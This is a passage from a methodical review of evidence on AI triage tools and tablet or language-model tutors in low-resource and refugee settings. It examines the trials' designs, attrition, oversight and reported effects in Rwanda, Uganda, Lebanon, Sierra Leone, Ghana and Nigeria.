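| Llama 4 Scout | 119 | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86 | 114 | 100 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 122 | 100 | 22 |
| Always "refer now" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Anywhere from none to all of Claude's errors could have been over-referrals. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four models, must have given at least 22 emergencies a same-day referral or an answer without a readable level. The safety score counts these answers as successes, even though a delay of several hours can kill a child with meningitis. This matters for remote clinics because the smallest model is the one that might run on a phone or local server without an internet connection.

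The correct answers are uncertain too. One author assigned them all without a panel of physicians, and he is the founder of a triage product that uses Claude, the model that scored best. The paper also lists 47 cases of uncomplicated malaria as suitable for treatment at the health centre but counts only 40 such cases. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that systems built around WHO guidelines outperform general-purpose models, but they gave all six models the same instructions, so the test can't support that conclusion.

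When the hospital is hours away, families referred there unnecessarily pay for transport and lose work, and they may ignore the next referral. A pre-launch test therefore has to report unnecessary referrals as well as missed emergencies, ideally in a table that counts the cases for each combination of correct triage level and level the model chose.

### Agreement with village health workers

In *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, Whitehead (2026) describes a pilot in four Ugandan districts of an AI-assisted system for monitoring illnesses with fever. Whitehead reports that, on real illnesses, the system agreed closely with the judgments of Village Health Teams, Uganda's community health workers. This suggests that the system fits the workers' practice, but it does not establish that either was right.

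Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people with fever are emergencies, and a health worker recognises 25 of them and raises no false alarms.

| What the software does | Agreement with the health worker | Emergencies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer as the health worker every time | 100% | 25 of 50 |
| Recognises every emergency, with no false alarms | 97.5% | 50 of 50 |
| Never flags anyone | 97.5% | 0 of 50 |

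Software that copies the health worker's mistakes gets the highest score. Perfect software and useless software get the same one.

The comparison can still save experts time. The software and the health worker disagree about the 25 people in the second and third rows, and a clinician who reviewed those cases would soon see which was right in each. The clinician would also have to check some cases where the software and the health worker agreed, because both can miss the same danger.

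Consistency with the workers' usual reports may be valuable in itself for monitoring outbreaks. But a clinic that wants to use the system for triage needs to test it against a reference standard.

### Simulated patients

A simulated patient is a trained actor who presents a fixed illness, so researchers know the right answer while testing under real working conditions. From June 2022 to February 2023, while Babyl was still running, Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues had actors make 1,461 visits to 81 Rwandan health facilities and 1,071 phone calls to Babyl. The actors described either malaria or a common cold and answered the clinicians' questions from a script. The visits tested the human clinicians, not the AI triage tool.

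For malaria, the right response was to order a malaria test, and clinicians did so in 93% of all visits, about as often by phone as in person. For the cold, the right response was to avoid unnecessary tests and medicines. Clinicians did this in only 26% of all visits, but Babyl's clinicians did it about 30 percentage points more often than those in the clinics. The reported differences imply rates of roughly 45% by phone and 15% in person.

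In some visits, the actors also asked for an antibiotic they did not need. In person, asking raised their chance of receiving it by 18 percentage points for malaria and 7 points for the cold. On the phone, it made no difference. A review of records would probably miss this effect, because a clinician is unlikely to write down that the patient asked for the drug.

They also found that after 24% of the calls, the actor could not locate the Babyl agent who was supposed to help them collect medicines or take a test at the health facility. Testing only the advice would have missed this problem, as would phoning a clinician.

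None of these scripts described an emergency, so the study could not measure missed emergencies. Actors also can't fake low blood oxygen or play a sick newborn. That matters less when testing a phone line or chatbot, which relies only on the patient's words. The participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment were in effect simulated patients for a chatbot, and the experiment revealed a weakness that did not show up in the models' own scores.

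Scripted emergencies are also an efficient way to measure a text-message service's recall, because each one tests whether the system raises the alarm. If a system misses 20% of such emergencies, 20 scripted messages have a 99% chance of exposing at least one miss. If it catches all 40 emergencies in a set of 40, its true miss rate for messages of that kind is probably below about 7%.

The scripts have to resemble what patients write. A physician elsewhere can decide the right response to each case in advance, and local women can put the case into their own words, including spelling mistakes and missing details. The agency also has to keep the scripts secret from the developer, who could otherwise adjust the software to pass them.

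A tool that passes its tests may still not improve patients' health. In the Nairobi trial, better treatment plans did not clearly reduce treatment failures. Rwanda's new clinic programme could measure the quality of treatment plans by sending simulated patients to its clinics, and measure health outcomes by following up real patients.

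## Tablet lessons for refugee children without trained teachers

In camp schools, as in camp clinics, few adults can tell whether the software is right. One solution is for experts to write and approve every explanation and exercise in advance. The tablet then presents them unchanged, and a facilitator keeps order and charges the batteries. Can't Wait to Learn, a programme from the charity War Child, works this way and has reached more than 200,000 children in seven countries. Children learn from such lessons, though the strongest evidence comes from schools that also had teachers. When lessons failed, it was often for reasons unrelated to the approved content.

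### Inside a Can't Wait to Learn lesson

Turner, Taha and colleagues (2022), in *A Proof-of-Concept Study of Can't Wait to Learn*, describe the version for out-of-school children in Lebanon. Suppose an 11-year-old Syrian girl who left school after first grade opens the mathematics game:

1. A placement test sets her starting level.
2. She explores a village of characters that the designers created together with out-of-school children in Lebanon. One of them asks for her help.
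3. To help, she watches a short instructional video and plays small number games, which tell her at once whether her answers are right.
4. When she has mastered one skill, the game moves her on to harder ones.

A child who gets stuck follows four "steps to independence". She watches the video again, then asks a friend. If that fails, the facilitator tries to draw the answer out of her, and explains it only as a last resort.

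*Scaling Education Innovations*, a War Child research brief by Turan, Turner and colleagues (2024), reports that the content follows each country's curriculum and that the education ministry approves it. The game runs offline on solar-charged tablets. UNICEF's *Solar-powered e-learning* explains that UNICEF gives a learning centre in Sudan a solar panel and 30 tablets, and the community builds the room.

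A mathematics teacher in the capital can therefore check a lesson on decimals once, and that check covers every child who sees it. But even if she approves every exercise, she may not foresee how children will experience the game. Children in Lebanon got bored repeating the same number games, and some found them too easy or too hard. The designers later reduced the repetition and let children make more mistakes in a row.

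### What the facilitator can oversee

In Lebanon, local organisations recruited facilitators who had worked with children before. Training covered basic tablet maintenance, classroom behaviour and the four steps, none of which takes much mathematics. Facilitators also told their supervisors when a child had been absent for three weeks.

In the fourth step, the facilitator has to explain the task. A facilitator who misunderstands decimals can add a mistake to a correct lesson, and neither the ministry's approval nor the tablet's records would reveal it. Observers found that facilitators often intervened too early, before the child had tried the other steps.

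Many facilitators were unsure of their role alongside the tablet, felt like passive observers and wanted to teach more. Turner and colleagues think a more active role could help children, partly because a person, unlike the software, can tell a slip from a real misunderstanding. That is plausible, but it would make children's learning depend more on what the facilitator knows, which fixed lessons are meant to avoid.

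### Evaluations in five countries

The evaluations differ a great deal in how much they can prove.

| Country | Design | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | Eight villages, not randomized, six months | 221 who had never been to school | Larger gains than in state lessons, by 0.90 SD in mathematics and in Arabic |
| Lebanon | 30 classes tested before and after, about 12 weeks, no comparison group | 390 out of school, most of them Syrian | Mathematics scores up by 0.3 SD |
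| Jordan | Public schools, not randomized, three months | Jordanian and Syrian pupils | Gains similar to those from ordinary lessons |
| Chad | 20 schools, not randomized, about four and a half months | 822 pupils in refugee and host communities | Effect on mathematics of 0.8 SD for girls and 0.2 SD for boys |
| Uganda | 30 schools, cluster-randomized, two terms | 1,507 pupils | Larger gains than in ordinary lessons, by 0.32 SD in literacy and 0.25 SD in mathematics |

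*Can't Wait to Learn* (Brown, Farag and colleagues, 2020) compared four Sudanese villages that used the tablets with four that had state-provided lessons for out-of-school children. According to War Child's *Can't Wait To Learn leads to significant academic improvements*, research assistants tested the children without tablets so that those used to the devices would have no advantage. The effect of 0.90 SD is very large for education. But the comparison villages already had a learning centre and the tablet villages had none, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. With only four villages in each group, one unusually good or bad facilitator could also have changed the result noticeably.

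Results were less favourable in Jordan, in a setting with refugees. *Scaling Education Innovations in Complex Emergencies* (De Hoop, Ring and colleagues, 2019) reports that tablets replaced 40% of lesson time and that pupils using them learned about as much as those in ordinary lessons. The evaluators suggest four reasons why they did not learn more: limited teacher training, faulty equipment, difficulty fitting the sessions into the school day, and boredom. War Child (2019) called the results positive. However, the Jordanian classes had teachers, so the results do not show that tablets can match ordinary lessons in a school without a teacher, where that would be valuable.

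The Ugandan trial is the strongest of the five. Its results, reported in the trial registry entry *Evaluating the effectiveness of Can't Wait to Learn* (ISRCTN, 2024), imply that the programme would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd in literacy. The tablets took up 40% of teaching time. Turan and colleagues note that splitting a class into tablet groups gives the teacher fewer pupils at a time, so smaller groups may explain part of the gain.

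The overall literacy figure hides differences between skills. Pupils with tablets became much better at hearing the sounds in words (0.58 SD) and somewhat better at reading aloud fluently (0.16 SD), but no better at understanding what they read (−0.02 SD). Their writing improved less than that of pupils in ordinary lessons (−0.15 SD). Parents in Sudan had asked for pencils and blackboards alongside the tablets, partly so that children could practise handwriting. Tracking pupils' progress through the game would not have revealed this weakness, nor would the ministry have found it by checking that the exercises were correct.

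The trial also excluded seven schools because they were in refugee settlements. So the best evidence is about children who had teachers and mostly lived outside the settlements. The two studies of out-of-school children with facilitators had weaker designs.

Summaries by supporters of the programme need checking too. In the Sudanese study, Brown and colleagues found that self-esteem improved in the comparison villages but not in those with tablets, though they doubted the questionnaire. Turan and colleagues, however, write that the study found a positive effect on self-esteem. In Chad, the programme's effect was four times as large for girls as for boys, but GPE KIX, the research fund that supported the study, states that girls learned four times more than boys. The difference in effect does not show how much boys learned in total.

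### Children missing from the final test

In Lebanon, 104 of the 390 children did not take the final test. The counts published by Turner and colleagues show who was missing.

| | Enrolled | Took the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the programme | 226 | 194 (86%) |
| Started but dropped out | 82 | 43 (52%) |
| Never attended a session | 82 | 49 (60%) |
| Total | 390 | 286 (73%) |

Testing only the children still in class at the end would have given results for half of those who enrolled. Turner and colleagues got results for many more by tracing children who had left, but the children for whom the programme had not worked were still the most likely to be missing.

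Such losses can raise the average score even when nobody has learned anything. Suppose 75 children score 90 points on the first test and 25 score 50, an average of 80. If the 25 weaker children leave and the others' scores stay the same, the average on the final test is 90. That false gain of 10 points is close to the 13-point rise in Lebanon. Turner and colleagues avoided the crudest form of this mistake by using a statistical model that accounts for each child's first score. But no model can recover what the missing children learned if they left for reasons connected with their learning.

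Of the 104 children who left, 35 had moved away, some back to Syria, and 12 had enrolled in formal school, which was a goal of the programme. The reason was unknown for 28%. Children who worked were about twice as likely to drop out. If a facilitator recorded only "absent", the records would not distinguish children who had started school from those who had started work.

Far fewer children missed the final test in the Ugandan trial. Only 69 of the 1,507 (5%) did, although 178 had stopped taking part during the trial, mostly because they had moved, changed schools or could not pay the fees. The researchers must therefore have found and tested at least 109 of those 178. Tracing pupils takes time and transport, but a camp school could at least keep the original enrolment list and report how many children on it took the test.

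### Visits and device records

War Child planned to visit every class in Lebanon each month, but its staff and partners made only 44 visits, covering about 2.4% of sessions, because other work took priority. A quarter of the sessions they visited did not have a tablet for every child, and in about a third the facilitator did not follow the four steps.

Visits can also be falsely reassuring, because an observer sees only the children who came, on a day when the class took place. Children spent the right amount of time on the tablets in 43 of the 44 observed sessions, but the average child attended only 46% of sessions.

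Device records cover the other days, logging every video and number game with the time and the result. These logs can show that nobody used the tablets for a week, or that a child has been stuck at one level for a month, but not why. In Lebanon, children who were behind their classmates in the game also tended to attend less. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether these children fell behind because they missed sessions or stopped coming because they were stuck.

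The logs also depend on a reliable link between each child and a tablet. In Sudan, technical faults erased some children's progress, which frustrated and demotivated them. In Uganda, each child's progress was tied to one device, and teachers tracked data by hand. War Child's *Scaling Access and Improving Continuity* (2025) announces an upgrade, starting in 36 schools, that lets children continue on any tablet and collects the records on a local server. This will save teachers work, but somebody still has to check the records and visit classes where something seems wrong.

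Visits are a minor expense compared with the equipment. Turan and colleagues put the annualised set-up cost in Uganda at €37 per child. Hardware made up 70% of total set-up and running costs, and solar power accounted for almost half of the hardware cost. Technical coaches, drivers, game maintenance and fuel for supervision trips together made up only 8% of the total. War Child estimates that sharing tablets between classes and using them in more grades could reduce the set-up cost to €12 per child and running costs to €5 a year.

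Finding people to make the visits after War Child leaves is harder. When the district government in Isingiro prepared to take over the programme, its officials had little time, so headteachers took on mentoring teachers. This is practical, but a headteacher reporting on her own school is less independent than a visitor.

### The Global Learning XPRIZE and Imagine Worldwide

The Global Learning XPRIZE, a $15 million competition, ran a 15-month test of whether children aged 7 to 10 in remote Tanzanian villages could learn to read, write and count with tablets. According to Carnegie Mellon University, home of one of the five finalists, each finalist's Swahili software went to 28 villages, while 30 others received tablets later and served as a comparison.

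At the start, more than 90% of the children could not read a single word of Swahili. That share fell by half, according to the organisers' press release, reposted by ChannelBiz. This is real progress, since 74% of the children had reportedly never been to school, but more than four in ten still could not read a word after 15 months. The fall also includes anything the children would have learned without tablets, so the comparison villages are needed to isolate the software's effect. All five products worked equally well in mathematics.

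The organisers also supplied solar charging stations, technical support and trained facilitators, as EdSurge's *The 5-Year, $15 Million Global Learning XPRIZE Competition Is Over* (2019) reports. Even so, *Toward Learning at Scale in Developing Countries* (McReynolds, Naderzad and colleagues, 2020) describes how software developers could not assume reliable electricity, fast internet or expert technical help in the villages, as they usually do. The researchers combined test scores with detailed device logs to examine how much a child's use of the software mattered, which they could not have done with test scores alone.

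One of the two winners was the nonprofit onebillion. Another nonprofit, Imagine Worldwide, uses onebillion's software in Malawi and ran a two-year randomized trial in two schools there, though COVID-19 closures interrupted it. After 13 months of use, pupils with tablets were 4.2 months ahead in literacy. They also returned from a seven-month closure with higher achievement than their classmates, according to The Conversation's *Malawi's school kids are using tablets to improve their reading*. Two schools are a narrow basis for a national programme, but Malawi is now introducing the tablets in all its primary schools. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry covers 348 schools in 11 districts and should show whether the gains continue without a small research team looking after every classroom.

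Imagine Worldwide has also worked in refugee camps. In Dzaleka camp in Malawi, it tested whether children aged 5 to 8 whose first language was not English could learn mathematics from software in English. In *EdTech as Supplemental Learning in Two Tanzania RCTs*, Levesque, Bardack and colleagues (2024) studied whether tablets could keep refugee children from forgetting their lessons during the break between school years. The Conversation reports solid gains across Imagine Worldwide's six trials, in settings that included refugee camps. A camp school needs to know how its own pupils cope with the language of the lessons, so an average over such different places is of limited use to it.

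Tablet use in Dzaleka continues. In March 2026 a local school organisation received 110 more tablets, according to *110 Learning Tablets Boost Digital Education at Fountain of Hope Malawi* (2026).

### Laptops with little teaching support in Peru

One Laptop per Child supplied cheap laptops to children in more than 40 countries. In Peru, researchers compared rural primary schools that received the laptops with schools that did not and found no effect on academic achievement after 15 months, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child*.

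*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed 531 schools for ten years to see whether the benefits needed more time to appear. It found no significant effect on academic performance, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on university enrolment, and some evidence that pupils progressed through the grades more slowly. Children became better at using computers, but their cognitive skills did not improve. Teachers had received some training but made little use of the laptops in class.

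Judged by the number of laptops delivered, the programme would have looked successful throughout. The researchers learned otherwise mainly from administrative records of grades and enrolment, which governments already collect. These records can track pupils for years without home visits, but they omit refugee children who cross a border or attend an unregistered school.

Unlike this programme, Can't Wait to Learn and onebillion's software come with a set sequence of lessons, regular sessions and an adult in the room. The studies do not separate the effects of these three, so they can't show whether a camp could leave one out.

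### Failures that approved lessons do not prevent

Each check reveals some failures and is blind to others.

| Failure | What can reveal it | What can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets uncharged or unused | Device logs | A count of tablets |
| Theft or breakage | A count of tablets | A test of the remaining pupils |
| Pupil stuck at one level | Device logs, an attentive facilitator | A short visit |
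| Lessons in a language pupils don't understand | Facilitators, parents and pupils | Approval against the national curriculum |
| Poor handwriting | A test given by outsiders | Progress in the game |
| Children who drop out | The original enrolment list | A test of those still in class |

Theft seems to have been less of a problem than one might fear. Teachers and programme staff in Uganda told de Hoop and colleagues that there had been no theft or damage, because the community regarded the tablets and solar panels as its own. The teachers and staff had an interest in saying so, and an inventory would be better evidence, though it would not show whether the equipment was being used. In Greece, portable libraries from another aid organisation were locked in containers after the project ended, and nobody was using them.

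Language is harder to check from a distance. A ministry official naturally compares a lesson with the national curriculum, which may be in a language that refugee pupils hardly speak. The test can also be in a language they don't fully understand. Turner and colleagues gave theirs in Modern Standard Arabic because the children spoke different dialects, and warn that pupils with little schooling may not have understood all of it. A low score could mean that a child can't subtract or that she didn't understand the question. A facilitator who speaks the child's language can find out which by asking her to repeat the task in her own words.

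### When software writes a new answer for each child

A fixed course, like a decision tree, is small enough for an expert to check completely before launch. Suppose a game contains 3,000 videos and exercises, and a teacher needs two minutes to check each. She can check the whole game in 100 hours, and that one check covers every school in the country. If a tutor built on a language model gives ten answers a day to each of 300 pupils in one school, checking all 3,000 answers would take 100 hours every day. The teacher could approve the instructions and examples given to the model, but she could check only a sample of its answers to the children.

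Fixed lessons also make other checks more informative. If 40 pupils in different classes are stuck at the same level, the lesson at that level is probably bad, and the designers can fix it for everyone. If each pupil has received a different explanation, finding the faulty ones is much harder. A trial result is also more likely to hold at the next school if the lessons are identical.

The facilitator's task changes most. She can do most of her job without judging the mathematics when lessons are fixed, but when an AI tutor generates the answers, she may be the only adult who sees a wrong explanation, and she may not recognise it. External tests, enrolment lists and usage logs can still be used, but they reveal a bad explanation only indirectly, after the child has learned from it.

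One advantage of generated answers is that they can address a pupil's particular mistake. A girl who thinks that 0.35 is larger than 0.4 may watch the same video three times without discovering her error. An AI tutor could keep part of this advantage by dividing the work as Noora's triage system does. The model would identify the pupil's misunderstanding, then choose from explanations that a teacher had approved. It might choose the wrong explanation, but it could not make up false mathematics.

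## AI tutors in Sierra Leone, Ghana and Nigeria

In three randomized trials, in Sierra Leone, Ghana and Nigeria, pupils learned more with tutors that use language models. But these pupils also had teachers, and extra staff monitored the lessons. The published results of the three trials don't include how often the tutors made mistakes.

### A mathematics lesson with Gemini

The largest of the three trials ran from October to December 2025 in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes how teachers used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini app that asks questions and gives hints instead of supplying the answer. A lesson had four steps:

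1. The teacher introduces the topic and checks what the class already knows.
2. Pupils work in pairs on a tablet or computer. One types, beginning with a prompt the teacher has written, and the other takes notes and helps to think. They swap roles in the next lesson.
3. The teacher leads a discussion of what the pairs have learned.
4. The teacher sums up the main points.

Teachers trained for one day. They were to use Gemini in two of the four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks, 12 hours in total. These lessons replaced ordinary ones, so the plan added no mathematics time.

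The trial covered 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 classes at 12 government-supported schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the classes to use Gemini. This design compares classes in the same school, so a good headteacher or a richer neighbourhood cannot explain the result. But ideas can spread between classes, and many teachers taught classes in both groups.

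A monitor at each school looked for spread from the Gemini classes to the comparison classes and recorded only two incidents, in which a pupil from a comparison class sat in on a Gemini lesson. But one comparison-class teacher told the researchers afterwards that he was "working hand in gloves" with the colleague who ran the Gemini class, consulting him on how to teach each topic. This probably made the tutor's effect look smaller than it was, and it shows that a monitor outside the classroom can see little.

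### How large the gain was, and for whom

Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher on the final test than the others, after adjustment for starting scores. If the tutor had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.029). The gain would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google and Fab AI equate it with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. An eight-week gain converts to more than a year of progress because the conversion implies that pupils there typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year.

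The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, or from almost nothing to a very large gain. The analysis plan, Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, committed the researchers to reading two main estimates together, one adjusted for starting scores and one not. The unadjusted estimate, 0.216 SD, is not statistically significant and appears only in the technical report's appendix. The adjusted estimate is the better guide because the Gemini classes happened to start about 0.17 SD lower, but readers of the main text would not learn that the two estimates differ.

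Of the pupils who took the first test, 93% in the Gemini classes and 91% in the others also took the final one. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) records that attrition was not correlated with treatment, but the appendix reports a small, statistically significant difference. Even if all the extra pupils who stayed in the Gemini classes had been top scorers, this would explain less than 0.1 SD of the effect.

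The tutor's effect varied widely between pupils. By the trial's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation (SD) above the reference score gained about 0.45 SD from the tutor, while one who started equally far below it gained about 0.06 SD. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 SD, but grade 7 pupils did 0.08 SD worse with Gemini than without it. Only 16 classes were in grade 7, so that loss may be due to chance, but the trial provides no evidence that the tutor helped the younger pupils.

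A camp school would care most about the pupils who start behind. Pupils' initial reading scores did not predict who benefited, but most pupils read poorly, and working in pairs may have helped the weakest readers. Eleven teachers told the researchers that poor reading and writing held pupils back, which is plausible because Gemini's replies were often long.

Google and Fab AI also highlight that 69.0% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached 12 hours of use, compared with about 5% for education technology that people use voluntarily. The comparison is weak because these pupils used the tutor in scheduled lessons with a teacher present. In its plan, Fab AI defines the hours as time present in Gemini lessons, so a pupil who sat beside a partner and typed nothing would still be counted as using the tutor for the whole lesson.

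### What a classifier found in 7,421 conversations

Google and Fab AI recorded all the conversations, which contained 113,344 messages, and removed personal details. They then had another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, classify them.

| What the model looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| Conversation kept to the term's mathematics topics | 97.4% of all messages |
| Pupils tried to build understanding or skill | 91.4% of all messages |
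| Pupils mainly wanted the solution | 5.0% of all messages |
| Tutor asked a guiding question | 76.4% of the tutor's messages |
| Tutor gave a direct solution | 2.1% of the tutor's messages |

The technical report doesn't mention anyone checking these labels. The researchers were more careful with their four focus groups of teachers, where at least two people coded each transcript and the team measured how well the coders agreed.

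The counting method also makes the tutor look better. The model labelled what pupils wanted once per conversation, and long conversations count for more in the total, so a pupil who asks for an answer, copies it and leaves barely affects the 5.0%. The 2.1% figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because if half of the messages came from the tutor, about 1,200 of them gave a direct solution, enough for one in every six conversations.

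Pupils asked for solutions less often as the weeks went by, with the share falling from 25% in the first week to 6% in the last, according to the technical report. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, presents such a shift as proof that pupils wanted to understand how to reach the answer. That may be true, but another possible explanation is that the teachers, who wrote the opening prompts, got better at writing them.

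None of the labels shows whether the tutor's mathematics was correct. Serious errors were probably uncommon, because the curriculum covered topics such as fractions, percentages and simple equations, which models of this kind handle well. But a mathematics teacher could have checked a random sample of 300 of the tutor's messages in five hours, at a minute each.

### What the teachers could see

During the lessons, the main check on the tutor was a teacher walking between the desks. The Gemini classes each had about 36 pupils working in pairs, so a teacher who walked round for the whole 45-minute lesson would have about two and a half minutes for each pair. One teacher described pupils "calling from all angles" for help.

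Teachers noticed some problems. Gemini sometimes strayed into angles during a lesson on whole numbers, and a teacher would tell the pair to type the topic again. Five teachers said pairs got different questions or examples, which made it hard to guide the class as a whole. Three complained about the length of the replies. The researchers sorted the teachers' remarks under 43 headings, and none was about mathematical errors, so either the tutor made few mistakes or the teachers did not recognise them.

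Twelve teachers said they had also learned from Gemini. One had not known that the zero in 305 is called a placeholder. This is a benefit in a country short of qualified teachers, but someone who learns a topic from the tutor is poorly placed to catch its mistakes on it. In *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025) registered a plan to test the teachers' mathematics as well as the pupils'. The technical report contains no results from a test of the teachers. Such a test could have shown how many teachers were able to check the tutor.

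Google had tried much closer supervision in Britain. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a human tutor supervised pupils' chats with its LearnLM tutor. That arrangement requires someone who knows the mathematics in every session, which schools in Port Loko lack.

### What depended on the research team

EducAid, a charity that runs schools in Sierra Leone, stationed one monitor at each of the 12 schools throughout the trial. The monitors charged and prepared the tablets, fixed technical faults, and logged absent teachers and cancelled lessons. Each monitor supported about four planned Gemini lessons a week, since schools had on average two Gemini classes with two planned lessons each. Even with this help, teachers named internet and power failures as a common problem.

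| Check or support | What it can catch | Without the research team |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher walking between pairs | Stuck pupils, replies on the wrong topic | Continues |
| Monitor at the school | Flat batteries, cancelled lessons, absent teachers | Ends unless somebody pays for it |
| Classification of conversations | Requests for answers, drift from the topic | Possible if the school or an agency can get the records |
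| Outside test and comparison classes | Whether pupils learned more | Ends, though a school can give a simpler test |

The teachers received no continuing coaching, which makes their part of the trial fairly realistic. Google DeepMind has also released its training guide. A school could therefore copy the lessons, but it would have to keep the tablets charged and connected on its own.

Google built the tutor and led the collaboration, and one of its staff led the writing of the technical report. Google.org and the Gates Foundation supported the work. Several safeguards limited Google's influence on the main result. Fab AI led the evaluation and finalised the analysis plan before seeing the final test scores. Oxford MeasurEd, a research consultancy, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Fab AI's plan promised to publish the analysis code, but the registry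 entry of May 2026 lists neither program files nor public data, so outside researchers cannot easily repeat the calculations.

### Rori on WhatsApp in Ghana

Rori, a mathematics tutor from the school network Rising Academies, is closer to a fixed course, with more than 500 short lessons that pupils take on WhatsApp. A pupil who struggles gets a hint first and then a worked solution. Language models help Rori interpret what pupils type and chat with them about their goals.

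*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested Rori in 11 of the network's schools. Five schools, chosen at random, gave pupils a phone for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall. Teachers helped only with technical problems. Between February and August 2023, these pupils improved by 5.1 questions on a 35-question test, compared with 2.1 for pupils in the other six schools. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations, and the running cost was about $5 per pupil.

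Missing test scores weaken this evidence. In the schools with Rori, 30% of the pupils who took the first test missed the last one, compared with 20% in the other schools, and the pupils who missed it had lower starting scores. Henkel and colleagues argue that this cannot affect the result because they measured each remaining pupil's growth. But if the missing pupils would have improved less than the rest, leaving out more of them from the Rori schools inflates the effect.

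The researchers also assigned whole schools but analysed the scores as if they had assigned each pupil separately. Pupils in one school resemble each other, so 43 pupils from the same school provide less information than 43 from different schools. The usual correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ measures how alike they are. The registered plan for a follow-up puts ρ at 0.09, based on the first test. With 43 pupils per school, the variance is 4.8 times as large and the margin of error 2.2 times as large. If pupils' growth was as similar within schools as their starting scores, a result that Henkel and colleagues report as highly significant becomes borderline.

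The first evaluation involved more staffing than one teacher per study hall suggests. It also relied on "frequent monitoring visits", according to the AEA RCT Registry's entry for the follow-up, *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024). The follow-up was to test whether other private schools and government schools could manage without those visits. Its 17 schools were enough to detect an effect of 0.49 SD or more, so it could easily miss one as large as the first trial's. A bigger trial, J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts*, is to include 45 schools and about 8,100 pupils.

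*Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (Levonian and Henkel, 2024) describes in unusual detail the safety checks on Rori's free-form conversations, in which the tutor discusses with pupils how practice improves ability. A filter checks each message against a list of swear words, and then a model scores it for categories such as harassment, sexual content and self-harm. After a milder violation, Rori asks the pupil to continue more appropriately. If a message suggests self-harm or a serious threat, Rori ends the conversation, tells the pupil that a real person needs to look at it, and alerts staff by email.

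Levonian and Henkel first had 17 educators and designers try to provoke bad replies, then tested the conversation with 109 pupils. They read a random 100 of those conversations and found nothing the filter had missed, though with a sample that small it could still miss something in up to about 3% of conversations. More than 8,000 pupils then used it at home. The filter classified one message as high-risk, but staff judged that it belonged in the milder category. The researchers also read 48 conversations that had come close to the filter's thresholds. In 40 of these, a pupil had written something that called for caution or correction, and the tutor failed to respond properly in three.

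This routine is practical for a small team because software selects the conversations most likely to need attention. But the software looks for offensive or dangerous content, so it would miss a message that confuses 2πr, the circumference of a circle, with πr², its area. Levonian and Henkel mention the risk of a model making this mistake.

### After-school English in Edo State

In Nigeria's Edo State, pupils used a general chatbot instead of a product made for schools. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at nine public secondary schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. Pupils aged about 15 stayed after school twice a week to practise English in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers gave them a prepared prompt for each topic and walked round to keep them on task. The teachers had received three days of training,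 which included the chatbot's tendency to make things up. Monitors recorded attendance, power failures and internet problems at each session.

The researchers allocated places by lottery among 1,328 pupils who had volunteered. At the end, pupils who won a place scored 0.24 SD higher in English than those who did not. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's own exam, which covered much more than the pilot's topics. This second result is valuable because the project team did not write the exam.

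The main weakness is that pupils without a place got no extra lessons, while those with one were offered up to 18 hours of additional English with a teacher in the room. The pilot therefore tested the whole after-school programme rather than the chatbot alone. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the result, because tutoring in large groups usually achieves little, but they propose a trial with teachers alone to check.

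In addition, 36% of pupils with a place and 50% of those without one missed the final test. De Simone and colleagues report that the effect remains positive under pessimistic assumptions about who was missing. The effect also depends heavily on one large school, Idia College. Without it, the effect on the overall test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. The researchers nevertheless project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD from a full school year, assuming that pupils would keep improving at the same rate for six times as long.

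| | Sierra Leone | Ghana | Edo State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random | 48 classes | 11 schools | 1,328 pupils |
| Comparison group | Ordinary mathematics lessons | Study hall without Rori | No extra lessons |
| Main effect | 0.26 SD in mathematics | 0.36 SD in mathematics | 0.24 SD in English |
| Took the final test, with tutor and without | 93% and 91% | 70% and 80% | 64% and 50% |
| Adults involved | Teacher, monitor at every school | Teacher for technical help, monitoring visits | Teacher, monitors |

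Sierra Leone provides the strongest evidence of the three. Stronger pupils also gained more in Edo, as did pupils from better-off homes. None of these trials took place in a refugee camp, and a facilitator could not do everything the teachers did in Port Loko or Benin City. The trials also provide little evidence about chatbots that support teachers instead of pupils, such as the International Rescue Committee's aprendIA.

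### Better practice, worse learning

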